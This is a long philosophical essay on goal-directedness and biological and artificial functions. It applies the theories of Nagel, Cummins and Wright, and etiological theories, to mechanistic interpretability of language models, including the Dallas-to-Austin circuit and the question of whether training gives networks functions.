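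*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* lists three objections that Nagel made to this program view. First, people do not normally mention programs when they define goal-directed processes. Second, Mayr's distinction between fixed "closed" programs and "open" programs, which learning can modify, is hard to apply. Third, a program can control a process that has no goal.

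Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as an example of a process that is not goal-directed. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the leg kicks. The nervous system produces this response in a fixed way, and the response is not persistent. If someone holds the leg down, the body does not raise the foot some other way. The reflex may still have a function in the body, since it helps people stay upright by resisting sudden stretches of the thigh muscle, but that would not give it a goal of its own.

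According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program inside an organism, so people must be judging by behaviour when they call something goal-directed. Okasha rightly replies that this confuses how we can tell that a process has a goal with what it is for a process to have one. The objection also has little force for computers, because engineers can read their programs.

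The knee-jerk objection does apply to computers. A computer printing payslips is run by a program, as is any computer running software. But if a fault corrupts one figure halfway through, an ordinary payroll program carries on and prints the wrong total. Being run by a program is therefore not enough for having a goal. On Nagel's view it isn't necessary either, since the Watt governor is goal-directed but has no program.

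### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau argues that no reading of the independence condition separates goal-directed systems from others. On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, yet this pendulum is no more goal-directed than one on a string. A stricter reading requires two independent forces that restore the goal state, as the kidneys and the muscles do. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets this requirement, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the centre. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles as well as the pendulum, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood.

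Alternatively, the independence might have to hold between the forces that disturb the system and those that restore it. This reading excludes the ball in the bowl, but it also excludes every goal-directed system that is working properly. Healthy kidneys, for example, remove more water when more comes in. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised this problem, and Nagel replied in 1977 that the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent apart from the match that the system itself brings about. Bedau answers that if the bowl were smashed, the ball would no longer return when pushed. The match between push and return therefore depends on the bowl's structure, just as the match in a steam engine depends on the governor. So Nagel's distinction between what laws of nature guarantee and what a system's organisation guarantees does not separate the ball from the steam engine.

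Bedau argues that a system can have a complicated causal connection between disturbance and correction and still have no goal. His example is a contraption in which a pendulum hangs from another pendulum and the length of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Requiring that the connection not be too simple therefore doesn't rule out every system without a goal.

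This pendulum does not refute the older feedback account of goal-directedness. The traffic on the bridge does not depend on how far the bob has strayed, so it cannot serve as an error signal. In a thermostat, a metal strip responds to the error and switches on a heater that has its own energy supply. As Tugby notes, requiring negative feedback excludes both pendulums and balls in bowls. Bedau says in a note that his conclusions extend to accounts based on feedback, but none of his pendulum examples shows this.

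### Whether goals must be good for something

Bedau thinks the ball and the pendulum are not goal-directed because value plays no part in their behaviour. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and the regulation of a steam engine is good for the people who use it, but nothing has to benefit when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

To test whether goal-directedness depends partly on benefit, Bedau imagines a creature with a balance organ made of a ball in a bowl. He also imagines people who put a ball in a bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. In both cases the ball moves exactly as it would in a bowl that served no purpose, but it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau concludes that the benefit accounts for at least part of the difference.

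Bedau uses "good for" to mean that something promotes the interests of a thing that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant does not want it. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and he allows that this condition may be met if a suitable person believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value.

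*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) similarly argues that the common claim that animals repeat "what works" already involves some notion of value. A toddler who has touched a hot stove will avoid it only because the toddler prefers not to be burned. Nahas, too, argues that a goal must belong to an agent, who benefits when the goal is achieved.

The example of the organ is less damaging to Nagel than it looks, because his theory also implies that the ball gains a function when it becomes part of the creature and contributes to a goal of that larger system. Bedau anticipates this reply and says that a larger system is not enough, since a ball-and-bowl system could be part of a lifeless solar system without anything having a goal. But Nagel requires the larger system to be goal-directed, and he could deny that the solar system is.

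Some goals seem to benefit nobody. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in a later paper, considered a weapon that turns out to pursue targets its designers never intended, in a plastic and persistent way. The weapon is still hunting those targets, even though its designers meant it to be useful in other ways. Bedau could say that "hunting" is only a figure of speech here, but the weapon, unlike a falling rock, adjusts its behaviour to keep pursuing its targets, and people nearby need to take that into account.

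Another reply is to accept that the ball is goal-directed, but only slightly. Tugby finds this reasonable, given that Nagel already allowed for degrees of goal-directedness. A concept that applies to almost everything can still be useful, as temperature is, although Nagel feared otherwise. The drawback is that "goal" then means something much weaker than what most people have in mind when they ask whether a machine is really trying to do anything.

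Recent goal-contribution accounts of function avoid the problem of the ball differently. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini keep Nagel's idea that a function is a contribution to a goal, but they list the biological goals instead of relying on a general theory of goal-directed systems. The goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A trait has a function if traits of its type regularly contribute to one of these. This excludes accidental contributions, such as a headache that saves someone's life by sending them out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys their office. A heart that cannot pump fast enough is malfunctioning because it does not make the contribution that hearts normally make.

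Dong and Piccinini's account explains what organs are for better than Nagel's does, since it gives a standard for malfunction and does not count pendulums as goal-directed. But it succeeds partly because it no longer tries to say what goals are in general. The goals it lists also look very much like the interests of living things, which is close to what Bedau wanted, although Dong and Piccinini describe them as what populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. A maze agent does not grow or reproduce, and its activity does not keep it in existence as an organism's does. On this account, the agent's parts could have functions by contributing to its users' goals, but the account does not say whether the agent has a goal of its own.

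### The goals of artificial agents

On the behavioural view, people can test whether an artificial agent has a goal by blocking its path or moving its target and seeing whether it compensates. The result does not depend on what the designers intended, and it can show that they were wrong about the agent's goal. Several researchers have tried to turn such tests into numerical measures of goal-directedness. Bedau's objection concerns what else a purpose requires, so it gives no reason to doubt the test results.

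The tests are not as good at identifying a single goal. Moving the coin may show whether an agent is after the coin or the corner where it had always been, but the agent might go to the coin in small mazes and to the corner in large ones. The behavioural view then describes precisely what the agent does in each size of maze, but gives no reason to call either the coin or the corner *the* goal.

A related difficulty is that when an agent fails to reach its goal, we cannot identify the goal from its behaviour alone. A missile may miss because its target released decoys, and a salmon may swim towards a stream that has dried up. The natural answer is that the salmon would have reached the stream if the stream had still been there. Tugby objects that such claims are unreliable. A dog pawing at the door of a cave wants to get out, but if the door opened, it might feel the cold and decide to stay.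 He also asks what could make such claims true, other than the dog's goals.

These objections are weaker for a network whose weights stay fixed. An experimenter can take an agent wandering in a maze without a coin, restore exactly the same state, add a coin and watch what happens. The weights and the layout of the maze determine the result, and neither involves a goal. But the experimenter still has to decide which trials count, and the dog's change of mind would again make that difficult.

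Behaviour also reveals little about how the agent works. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it. The spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, though they look as if they are planning a route. Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything important in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. A thermostat's dial might be an example. The grids of numbers that encode the cheese's location in the maze-solving network are not clearly such a state, because a network could represent where the cheese is without representing reaching it as a goal.

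Malfunction is a more serious problem, because the behavioural view cannot account for it. Suppose a faulty thermostat, set to 20 degrees, reliably keeps the room at 30. By Nagel's conditions, its goal is 30 degrees, and it achieves that goal. Bedau makes the same point about defective systems in general. We can call the thermostat faulty only by a standard other than its behaviour, such as the setting on the dial or the wishes of the people in the room. The same is true of an agent that reliably goes to the corner and ignores the coin.

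It is also unclear what goal a language model has, if it has one. The self-repair in GPT-2 is poor evidence of persistence towards the right answer, because the rescaling step behind part of it would strengthen a wrong prediction as readily as a right one. A language model that works as an agent is a better candidate for goal-directedness. If its first attempt to repair a piece of software fails, it may try a second and a third, which is plastic and persistent behaviour. It will pursue something else if given a different instruction, so the goal belongs to the model together with its instructions. The model's attention heads keep the same weights throughout. If a head's function were its contribution to the goal of the whole system, that function could change with every request, even when the head was doing the same thing each time.

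## Functions as contributions to what a system can do

In Robert Cummins's theory, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do, whether or not the system is trying to do it. Philosophers call this a causal-role function. A language model has the same abilities whatever the request, so an attention head can have the same function across requests, even if the model has no goals.

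### The assumptions Cummins rejected

Cummins thought that Hempel, Nagel and almost everyone else who wrote about functions had made two assumptions without defending them. One was that citing a part's function explains why the part is there. The other was that a function is an effect that contributes to some special condition or activity of the whole system, such as its health.

He accepted the first assumption only for artifacts such as sundials, where a maker's reason for including a part can explain its presence. Cummins denied that natural selection does the same for organisms, using the example of the contractile vacuole, a small pouch with which single-celled protozoans expel water. In fresh water, a protozoan constantly absorbs water and would burst without the vacuole. Some protozoans in the sea also have vacuoles, although they tend to lose water. Cummins thought that the vacuole's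 presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both places, so the explanation cannot be that it removes excess water. In his view, a protozoan has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan for one. Mutations alter such plans whether or not the changes are useful, and selection only weeds out the bad plans.

This argument is the least convincing part of Cummins's case. It may be right about an individual protozoan, but people who ask why protozoans have vacuoles usually want to know why the trait is common. A good answer is that many of their ancestors survived by expelling water, and it works even for descendants that no longer need to. Cummins's theory doesn't depend on this argument, though. It is about what vacuoles enable the cell to do, which a biologist must know before explaining how they helped protozoans survive.

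The second assumption requires a way of choosing the special condition, because every effect contributes to something. A beating heart makes the circulatory system noisy, and an appendix makes its owner vulnerable to appendicitis. Hempel chose "proper working order", but to be in working order is to be able to perform one's functions, so the definition is circular. Health and survival are not right either. In some species of salmon, the sex organs kill the fish by functioning properly. Adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not its function. Counting only the effects that help a species survive would solve the problem of the salmon, but it would wrongly imply that wings lose the function of enabling a bird to fly once flying stops being useful. Cummins also objected that even a list of conditions that picked out exactly the effects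 biologists call functions would not explain why they call them that.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

According to Cummins, people speak of functions when they explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities that, in the right organisation, amount to the original. Other capacities can be explained by a general law alone. A submerged cork rises because the water pushes it up with a force greater than its weight, and explaining this does not require describing how the cork's parts work together.

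His model is an assembly line. No worker can make the whole product, but each can do one task, and doing the tasks in the right order produces it. A worker may have other abilities, such as singing, but their function on the line is the ability we cite to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, a worker may have a function in making one and none in making the other.

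In Cummins's definition, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *G*, just in case:

1. *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*; and
2. *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* to do *G*, partly by citing the capacity of *x* to do *F*.

For the heart, *F* is pumping and *G* is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. People seldom mention the analysis because everyone has the same one in mind, so "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true without any context. The definition doesn't require *G* to be good for anything, or *x* to be in the system because it does *F*. It also handles Cummins's kidneys, since the left one can help explain how his body removes waste even though the right one could do so alone.

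According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins later divided this kind of explanation into two stages. The first analyses the capacity into simpler ones, and the second finds the physical parts that have those simpler capacities. For example, an analysis of colour vision might say that an eye can tell colours apart if it contains several detectors that respond differently to different wavelengths and something that combines their responses. The same analysis could be true of a camera. Physiologists completed the explanation for human beings by finding three kinds of cone cell in the retina, each with its own pigment. They can then ask how a pigment responds to light and repeat the procedure with its molecules, until the explanation requires only ordinary chemistry.

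Cummins thought that analysing a capacity into smaller ones is more interesting when the smaller capacities are simpler than the one they explain, more different from it in kind, and linked by a more complex organisation. The third condition follows from the first two, because a wider gap between what the parts can do and what the whole can do leaves more for the organisation to explain. His best example is the computer. Storing ones and zeros is nothing like solving a logic problem, so it is informative to learn how a machine can solve one by storing ones and zeros many times.

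### From Dallas to Austin

Cummins left the intentions of designers and users out of his theory, partly because what a thing does may differ from what they intended. In 1975 he gave "complex computers" as an example. Trained neural networks are a better one, since no engineer chooses their weights one by one.

Much interpretability research follows his two stages, though often in reverse. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual practice as first finding the smallest part of a network responsible for some behaviour, called a circuit, and then explaining each of its components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives AI agents a routine for the second step. The agent observes a component, proposes a functional role for it, tests the proposal, labels the component, and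 then describes how information flows through the whole circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that researchers often show that a component makes a difference without showing what it does. Its principles require them to establish a component's causal relevance, then its causal role, and then how the components are organised, which is very close to what Cummins asked for.

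In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". There are at least two possible analyses of this capacity. The model might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then identify Austin as the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same answer, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to distinguish them.

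A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate what the model's neurons calculate, using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at texts that activate them. For the Dallas sentence, they then calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others and the final answer, discarded the features that had little effect, and grouped similar ones by hand. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

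In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the score of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin". So the analysis contains a capacity to get from a city to its state and another to get from a state to its capital, and the output of the first is the input to the second.

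This diagram describes the imitation, and the original model might work differently. To check, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups, then intervened in the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

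In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas group of features and activated a California group. They had found the California group by applying the same analysis to a sentence about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, because the sentence still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it suggested California. This is good evidence that a later part of the model looks up the capital of whatever state an earlier part has supplied. Features for places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, so this later part may be less general than "find the capital of a place".

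Lindsey and colleagues found both the two-step path and the memorised route, in which the Dallas features connect directly to "Austin". Both analyses are therefore partly true of the same answer, and the Dallas features have a function in each.

### How far the result extends

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes, such as their account of how the model plans rhymes, capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the method's imitation of a smaller model. Running on its own, the imitation produced the same next word as the original in about half of a set of moderately difficult cases. The researchers can add corrections that make the two match exactly for any single sentence, but nobody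 can interpret those corrections. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later paper, examines the kind of imitation that Lindsey and colleagues used in the Dallas case. In a small network whose workings were already known, the imitation could replace a calculation in several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results, because a feature in an early layer of the imitation can write directly to every later layer. The error therefore tends to hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step, but some of the direct route from Dallas to Austin may be an artefact of the imitation.

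One way to avoid the problem is to study the model itself instead of an imitation of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced individual neurons in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on fifty questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the answer. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups matching those of Lindsey and colleagues. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model give the state instead of its capital on most of the fifty questions.

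Two different models, studied by different methods, yielded the same analysis, which is striking. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for, and their 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the ones they found. A second paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses the first worry by automating the grouping and labelling, and it again recovered an interpretable circuit for the capitals task.

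Other research suggests that two-step recall has a similar structure elsewhere but is far from universal. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the intermediate answer in a model's activations and places the transition from the first step to the second at the fifth layer. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion pieces of text, failed at what may be the simplest possible two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year. No model did reliably better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. These facts were new to the models, whereas a model may have read many times that Dallas is in Texas. The Dallas result therefore shows how some models combine some familiar facts, but does not establish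 a general ability to reason silently in two steps.

By Cummins's criteria, the Dallas analysis is only moderately interesting. Recalling which state a city is in is simpler than the original task, but it is still recalling a fact, and the organisation consists mainly of doing one step before the other. Most of what is puzzling about the original capacity is still unexplained in the two smaller ones. A joint review by several research groups, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, similarly notes that attribution graphs are "execution traces" of a single prompt and do not directly show how a model stores facts in general. A fuller explanation would repeat the analysis on each step until it reached multiplication and addition, which are nothing like knowing the capital of Texas.

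### Dirt in a pipe and the sound of the heart

The most common objection to Cummins is that his account counts too many effects as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Paul Griffiths, in which a piece of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, so it seems to have a function. Ruth Millikan's example is the thumping of the heart. Doctors can listen to it, but biologists do not say that hearts are for making noise.

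Cummins had discussed a case like Millikan's in 1975. Every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound, and together the sounds form a "circulatory noise". The heart can beat at different rates, which explains why the noise can have different tempos. This account is true and has the form of a functional analysis, but it explains a noise by smaller noises with almost no organisation, so Cummins thought talk of functions here was strained and pointless. One can say the same about the dirt, since blocking a liquid is neither much simpler than controlling its flow nor very different from it.

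Cummins admitted that this makes talk of functions appropriate only to a degree. How appropriate it is also depends on the surroundings. If the pipe belonged to a complicated heating system, an engineer might have to mention the dirt, along with the pumps and sensors, to explain how the system keeps a building warm. The dirt would then have the same causal-role function as a manufactured valve. Cummins should accept this, because a plumber who cleaned the pipe without knowing what the dirt did would break the heating. The suggestion that the dirt is *supposed* to be there sounds wrong, but his definition doesn't imply it.

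Neural networks contain parts whose contributions, like that of the dirt, look accidental. One of the neurons that Arora and colleagues assigned to the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with finding its capital. These parts may contribute to the answer only because they happen to be connected with Texas. Anyone predicting the effect of switching them off still needs to know about their contribution, so it would be unhelpful to withhold the word "function" because that contribution looks accidental.

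According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies proposed a firmer restriction, under which an effect is a function only if it belongs to a hierarchy in which lower-level parts produce a higher-level capacity. This excludes the heartbeat's shaking of the breastbone, which adds nothing to any larger capacity of the body. It does not exclude heart sounds if the patient and the doctor count as a single system with a capacity for diagnosis. Heart sounds are also a problem for rival theories. Cummins mentions Frankfurt and Poole's observation that heart sounds contribute to health and survival because doctors use them.

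### Whether the analyst decides

If functions are relative to an analysis, they may seem to depend on the analyst's interests. Cummins accepts that the choice of which capacity to analyse does depend on them. The heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise-maker relative to circulatory noise, and there is no further fact about which is its real function.

This kind of dependence is fairly harmless. Researchers choose which capacity to explain, but their choice does not make the explanation correct. If suppressing the Texas features had made no difference to anything, those features would have had no function in the answer, however interested the researchers were in geography. The same features can have other functions in other tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models hold the intermediate steps of silent reasoning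 in a form that many later calculations can use. A representation of Texas may therefore help a model name a capital in one sentence and a governor in the next. Once researchers specify the capacity, there is a definite answer about what the representation contributes to it.

A more serious worry is that the choice of method may determine what researchers find. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every technique requires researchers to assume in advance which units matter, such as neurons or attention heads, and that an analysis built on the wrong units will fail. The joint review gives an example from arithmetic, in which two analyses assign quite different functions to the parts of language models. One line of research suggests that the models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for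 the same task show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers.

The tests that researchers use to choose between analyses also leave room for judgement. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways removal experiments vary and re-examines three published circuits, whose measured success depended heavily on these differences. The name-completing circuit in GPT-2 did much worse under a more precise test than in the original study.

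Automation removes some of this judgement. Arora and colleagues score a description of a group of neurons by how well another language model can use it to predict the group's behaviour. For eight groups from the capitals task, automatic descriptions did about as well as human ones at predicting which words activate a group, and better at predicting its effect on the answer. But the researchers still chose the number of groups by hand.

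Cummins's definition requires an analysis to be adequate, so he can treat all this as uncertainty about whether one is. This reply is right as long as further evidence could settle the matter. If two incompatible analyses passed every possible test equally well, he would have to say that a part has one function relative to the first and another relative to the second. Addition isn't yet such a case, because the joint review suggests that attribution graphs may be breaking up a geometrical structure that the model really has.

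### No room for malfunction

Karen Neander raised a different objection, that biologists ascribe functions to organs that cannot perform them. A heart malformed from birth may be unable to pump blood. By the first clause of Cummins's definition, pumping is then not its function, so the heart does not count as failing to do what it is supposed to do.

Cummins accepts this consequence. He allows that people can say a safety device that can't prevent accidents has the function of preventing them, but only if they are referring to what its designer intended, and he sets that use aside. Davies also accepts the consequence and claims that natural traits cannot malfunction at all. In his view, people call a heart defective because it looks like other hearts and they expect it to behave like them. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder add that anatomists can classify a malformed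 heart as a heart by its structure and its shared ancestry with other hearts, without knowing what it does.

Amundson and Lauder's reply explains how a broken part can keep its name, but not in what sense the part is broken. In a neural network, for example, every component can be identified by its position. If further training causes an attention head to stop copying names, researchers can still identify it as the sixth head in the ninth layer, but that position doesn't imply that the head ought to copy names.

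In a more complex example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress these default features, and the model then answers. When asked for a paper by one researcher, the model named a paper that the researcher had not written. They found some evidence that the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the default features, although the model could not name a paper by that person. They describe this as an incorrect guess by the model about what it knows.

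No part of the model had lost any capacity. The familiarity features suppressed the default as they do when the model answers correctly, and a causal-role analysis explains the correct answers and the wrong one equally well. Calling the wrong answer a failure requires the further claim that these features should suppress the default only when the model has the answer. The analysis can supply a conditional standard: if the model is to avoid crediting people with papers they did not write, familiarity must not be enough to suppress the default. An engineer can use this standard to see what to change. But the analysis gives no reason to prefer that goal to its opposite, and someone who wanted a machine for producing plausible but false references could use the same diagram to improve it.

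### Functions without purposes

A causal-role function is not a purpose. Cummins himself blamed much of the confusion about functions on philosophers who did not distinguish functional from teleological explanation. His theory also does not support ascribing goals. On his view, a whole organism has a function only as part of something larger, such as a hive or an ecosystem. A language model could likewise have a causal-role function in a company that uses it, but this would not mean that the model is trying to do anything.

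A component can have a causal-role function in a capacity that nobody wanted. Arora and colleagues also applied their automated method to a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons responsible for the result. Those groups have a causal-role function in giving harmful advice, in the same sense that the Texas group has one in naming Austin, but it would be very odd to say that they are for giving harmful advice.

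Philip Kitcher argued that all talk of functions rests on some notion of design, whether the source is a person or natural selection. The harmful-advice neurons are hard to fit into that view, unless one denies that they have a function in producing the advice. Peter Godfrey-Smith's position suits them better. He thinks there are several concepts of function. The causal-role concept belongs to physiology, which asks how a system works, while an evolutionary concept belongs to the study of why organisms have the traits they do. Interpretability researchers are mostly doing physiology. When they say that a component tracks the subject of a sentence, experiments can show that the statement is literally true. It is part of a mechanistic explanation and implies nothing about what the component is supposed to do.

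## Whether training gives an AI system functions and goals

A causal-role analysis describes what a part does but gives no standard by which the part could fail. Etiological theories derive that standard from a thing's history. On these theories, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, and the thing keeps this function even when it cannot produce the effect. Neural networks seem to have a suitable history, because training changes a network's weights according to their effects. If this is the right kind of history, some parts of a network are supposed to do what they do. There is also an argument that one kind of training, reinforcement learning, gives a whole system goals.

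### Wright's formula

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

A heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets only the second. The formula also fits artifacts. A can opener, for example, is in the drawer because it opens cans. Wright wanted a single account of organs and artifacts, so he left open how doing Z leads to X's being there.

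As a result, the formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a hose leaks gas that poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose. The leak persists because it poisons people, and the poisoning results from the leak, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a more specific history. For Millikan, a thing gets its function from belonging to a line of copies. Today's hearts are copies, by way of genes, of earlier hearts, which kept being copied because they pumped blood. Neander held that a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour it. The leak has no function on either account, because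 it is not a copy of earlier leaks and was not selected over any alternative.

These theories allow for malfunction. A heart malformed from birth is still supposed to pump, even if it never has, because it descends from hearts that did. A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan's example is sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Fertilising eggs is still their function, because the rare successes explain why sperm exist today. These explanations don't involve backward causation, because the pumping that explains a heart happened before that heart existed.

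### What selection explains

Cummins's protozoans test this account because they all inherit their vacuoles, but some that live in the sea do not need to expel water. Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the etiological theory handles the marine protozoans by tying functions to recent selection. If their recent ancestors would have done just as well without vacuoles, expelling water is no longer the vacuoles' function, although it once was.

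Neander answered the point about inheritance. A complicated organ requires many mutations, and the later ones are far more likely to arise in an organism that already has the earlier ones if selection has made those common. Selection therefore helps to explain why a plan for the organ exists at all, as well as why bad plans are rare.

Nagel objected in 1977 that natural selection is not literally an agent and does not do anything. Organisms with some traits leave more offspring than organisms with other traits, and "selection" is a name for the outcome. He was right, but the etiological theory doesn't need an agent, only that an effect of earlier hearts be among the causes of later ones. His objection applies better to the view that selection gives organs purposes the way an inventor gives an invention a purpose. A diseased heart fails to meet a standard set by what earlier hearts did, whether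 or not anyone wants the heart to meet it.

### Gradient descent as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a language model is a form of artificial selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do, so the function of an arrangement is its role in reducing error. They admit a "crucial disanalogy", since mutations are random whereas gradient descent changes the weights to reduce error. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) likewise counts gradient descent as cumulative selection and concludes that allowing a biased search "seems to do little harm".

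Selection does not seem to need random variation to produce functions. If useful mutations were more common than harmful ones, animals would still have hearts because hearts pump blood. But selection, as people ordinarily understand it, requires several things to select from, and gradient descent adjusts a single network, so the worse networks it avoids never exist.

Garson has proposed a wider theory, on which a function can come from differential retention as well as differential reproduction. Connections between nerve cells, for example, don't reproduce, but some persist while their competitors wither away, and those that persist have the function of doing whatever made them persist. The theory looks promising for neural networks, whose parts don't reproduce either. But Garson also requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Otherwise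 a hard rock on a beach would have the function of being hard, because hard rocks outlast soft ones. He also distinguishes selection among existing connections from what he calls construction, in which activity shapes a connection as it forms. Only selection gives functions on his theory, and gradient descent looks more like construction.

Parts of a network can nevertheless compete in something like Garson's sense. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, where nine plus five is two. At first the network memorised answers, so it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it had learned a general method that represents numbers as positions on a circle. The network contained both methods for a while, and then the memorising components disappeared.

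This training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Under weight decay, a weight stays large only if training keeps restoring it because it helps reduce the error. A part that persists for a long time has therefore probably been contributing something. Without weight decay, a part that doesn't affect the error stays as it was, so its survival is not evidence that it has a function.

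Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a very simple version, in which a system tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. The same model describes evolution if we treat the weights as the proportions of different types in a population, and success as fitness. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often have the model write several answers to a question, then make the answers that scored well more likely. The competing alternatives actually exist in this case, but they are answers, so the competition selects behaviour directly and parts of the network only indirectly.

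Some accounts of functions do not require selection. According to Butlin, the philosopher Nicholas Shea treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions alongside natural selection, because both processes preserve features on account of their effects and enable a system to bring about outcomes robustly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also hold that learning may be enough without selection.

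This is probably the better course, because gradient descent falls somewhere between selection and design. An inventor includes a part after working out what it would do. Gradient descent also depends on calculating what a change would do, but nobody intends the particular change. Wright's formula was meant to cover both selection and design, so it would be odd to exclude a process that shares features with each. However, a list of approved processes doesn't explain why learning gives functions and a poisonous leak does not. Butlin adds that forms of learning themselves have functions, which come from natural selection or from designers. This does distinguish learning from the leak, but it means that the functions of a network's parts depend partly on the purposes of the people who built the training procedure.

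Cummins's objection about inheritance is weaker for networks than for protozoans. Training changes an individual network, rather than only making a kind of part common in a population, so it can explain why that network has the part.

### Whether a chatbot only predicts words

If training gives functions, a language model may have functions besides predicting the next word of a text, which is what developers first train it to do. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that people who call the model just a next-word predictor have already gone beyond its bare mechanism, since every step it takes is only multiplying numbers. People call it a next-word predictor because training adjusted the multiplication to improve the predictions. If that is a good reason, further training for a different result should add a further function.

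Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but after children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers seem to have left the basic product much the same, so they think it is still "just a water displacer". They liken a chatbot to Play-Doh because its developers go on to train it to answer questions and give advice.

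The verdict on WD-40 is doubtful on an etiological theory. If the company keeps selling the unchanged formula because customers like how it loosens bolts, the product is there because it lubricates, which meets Wright's conditions. By the same reasoning, a language model might acquire a new function if a company keeps it in service for its advice, even without retraining. That function would come from the people who deploy the model.

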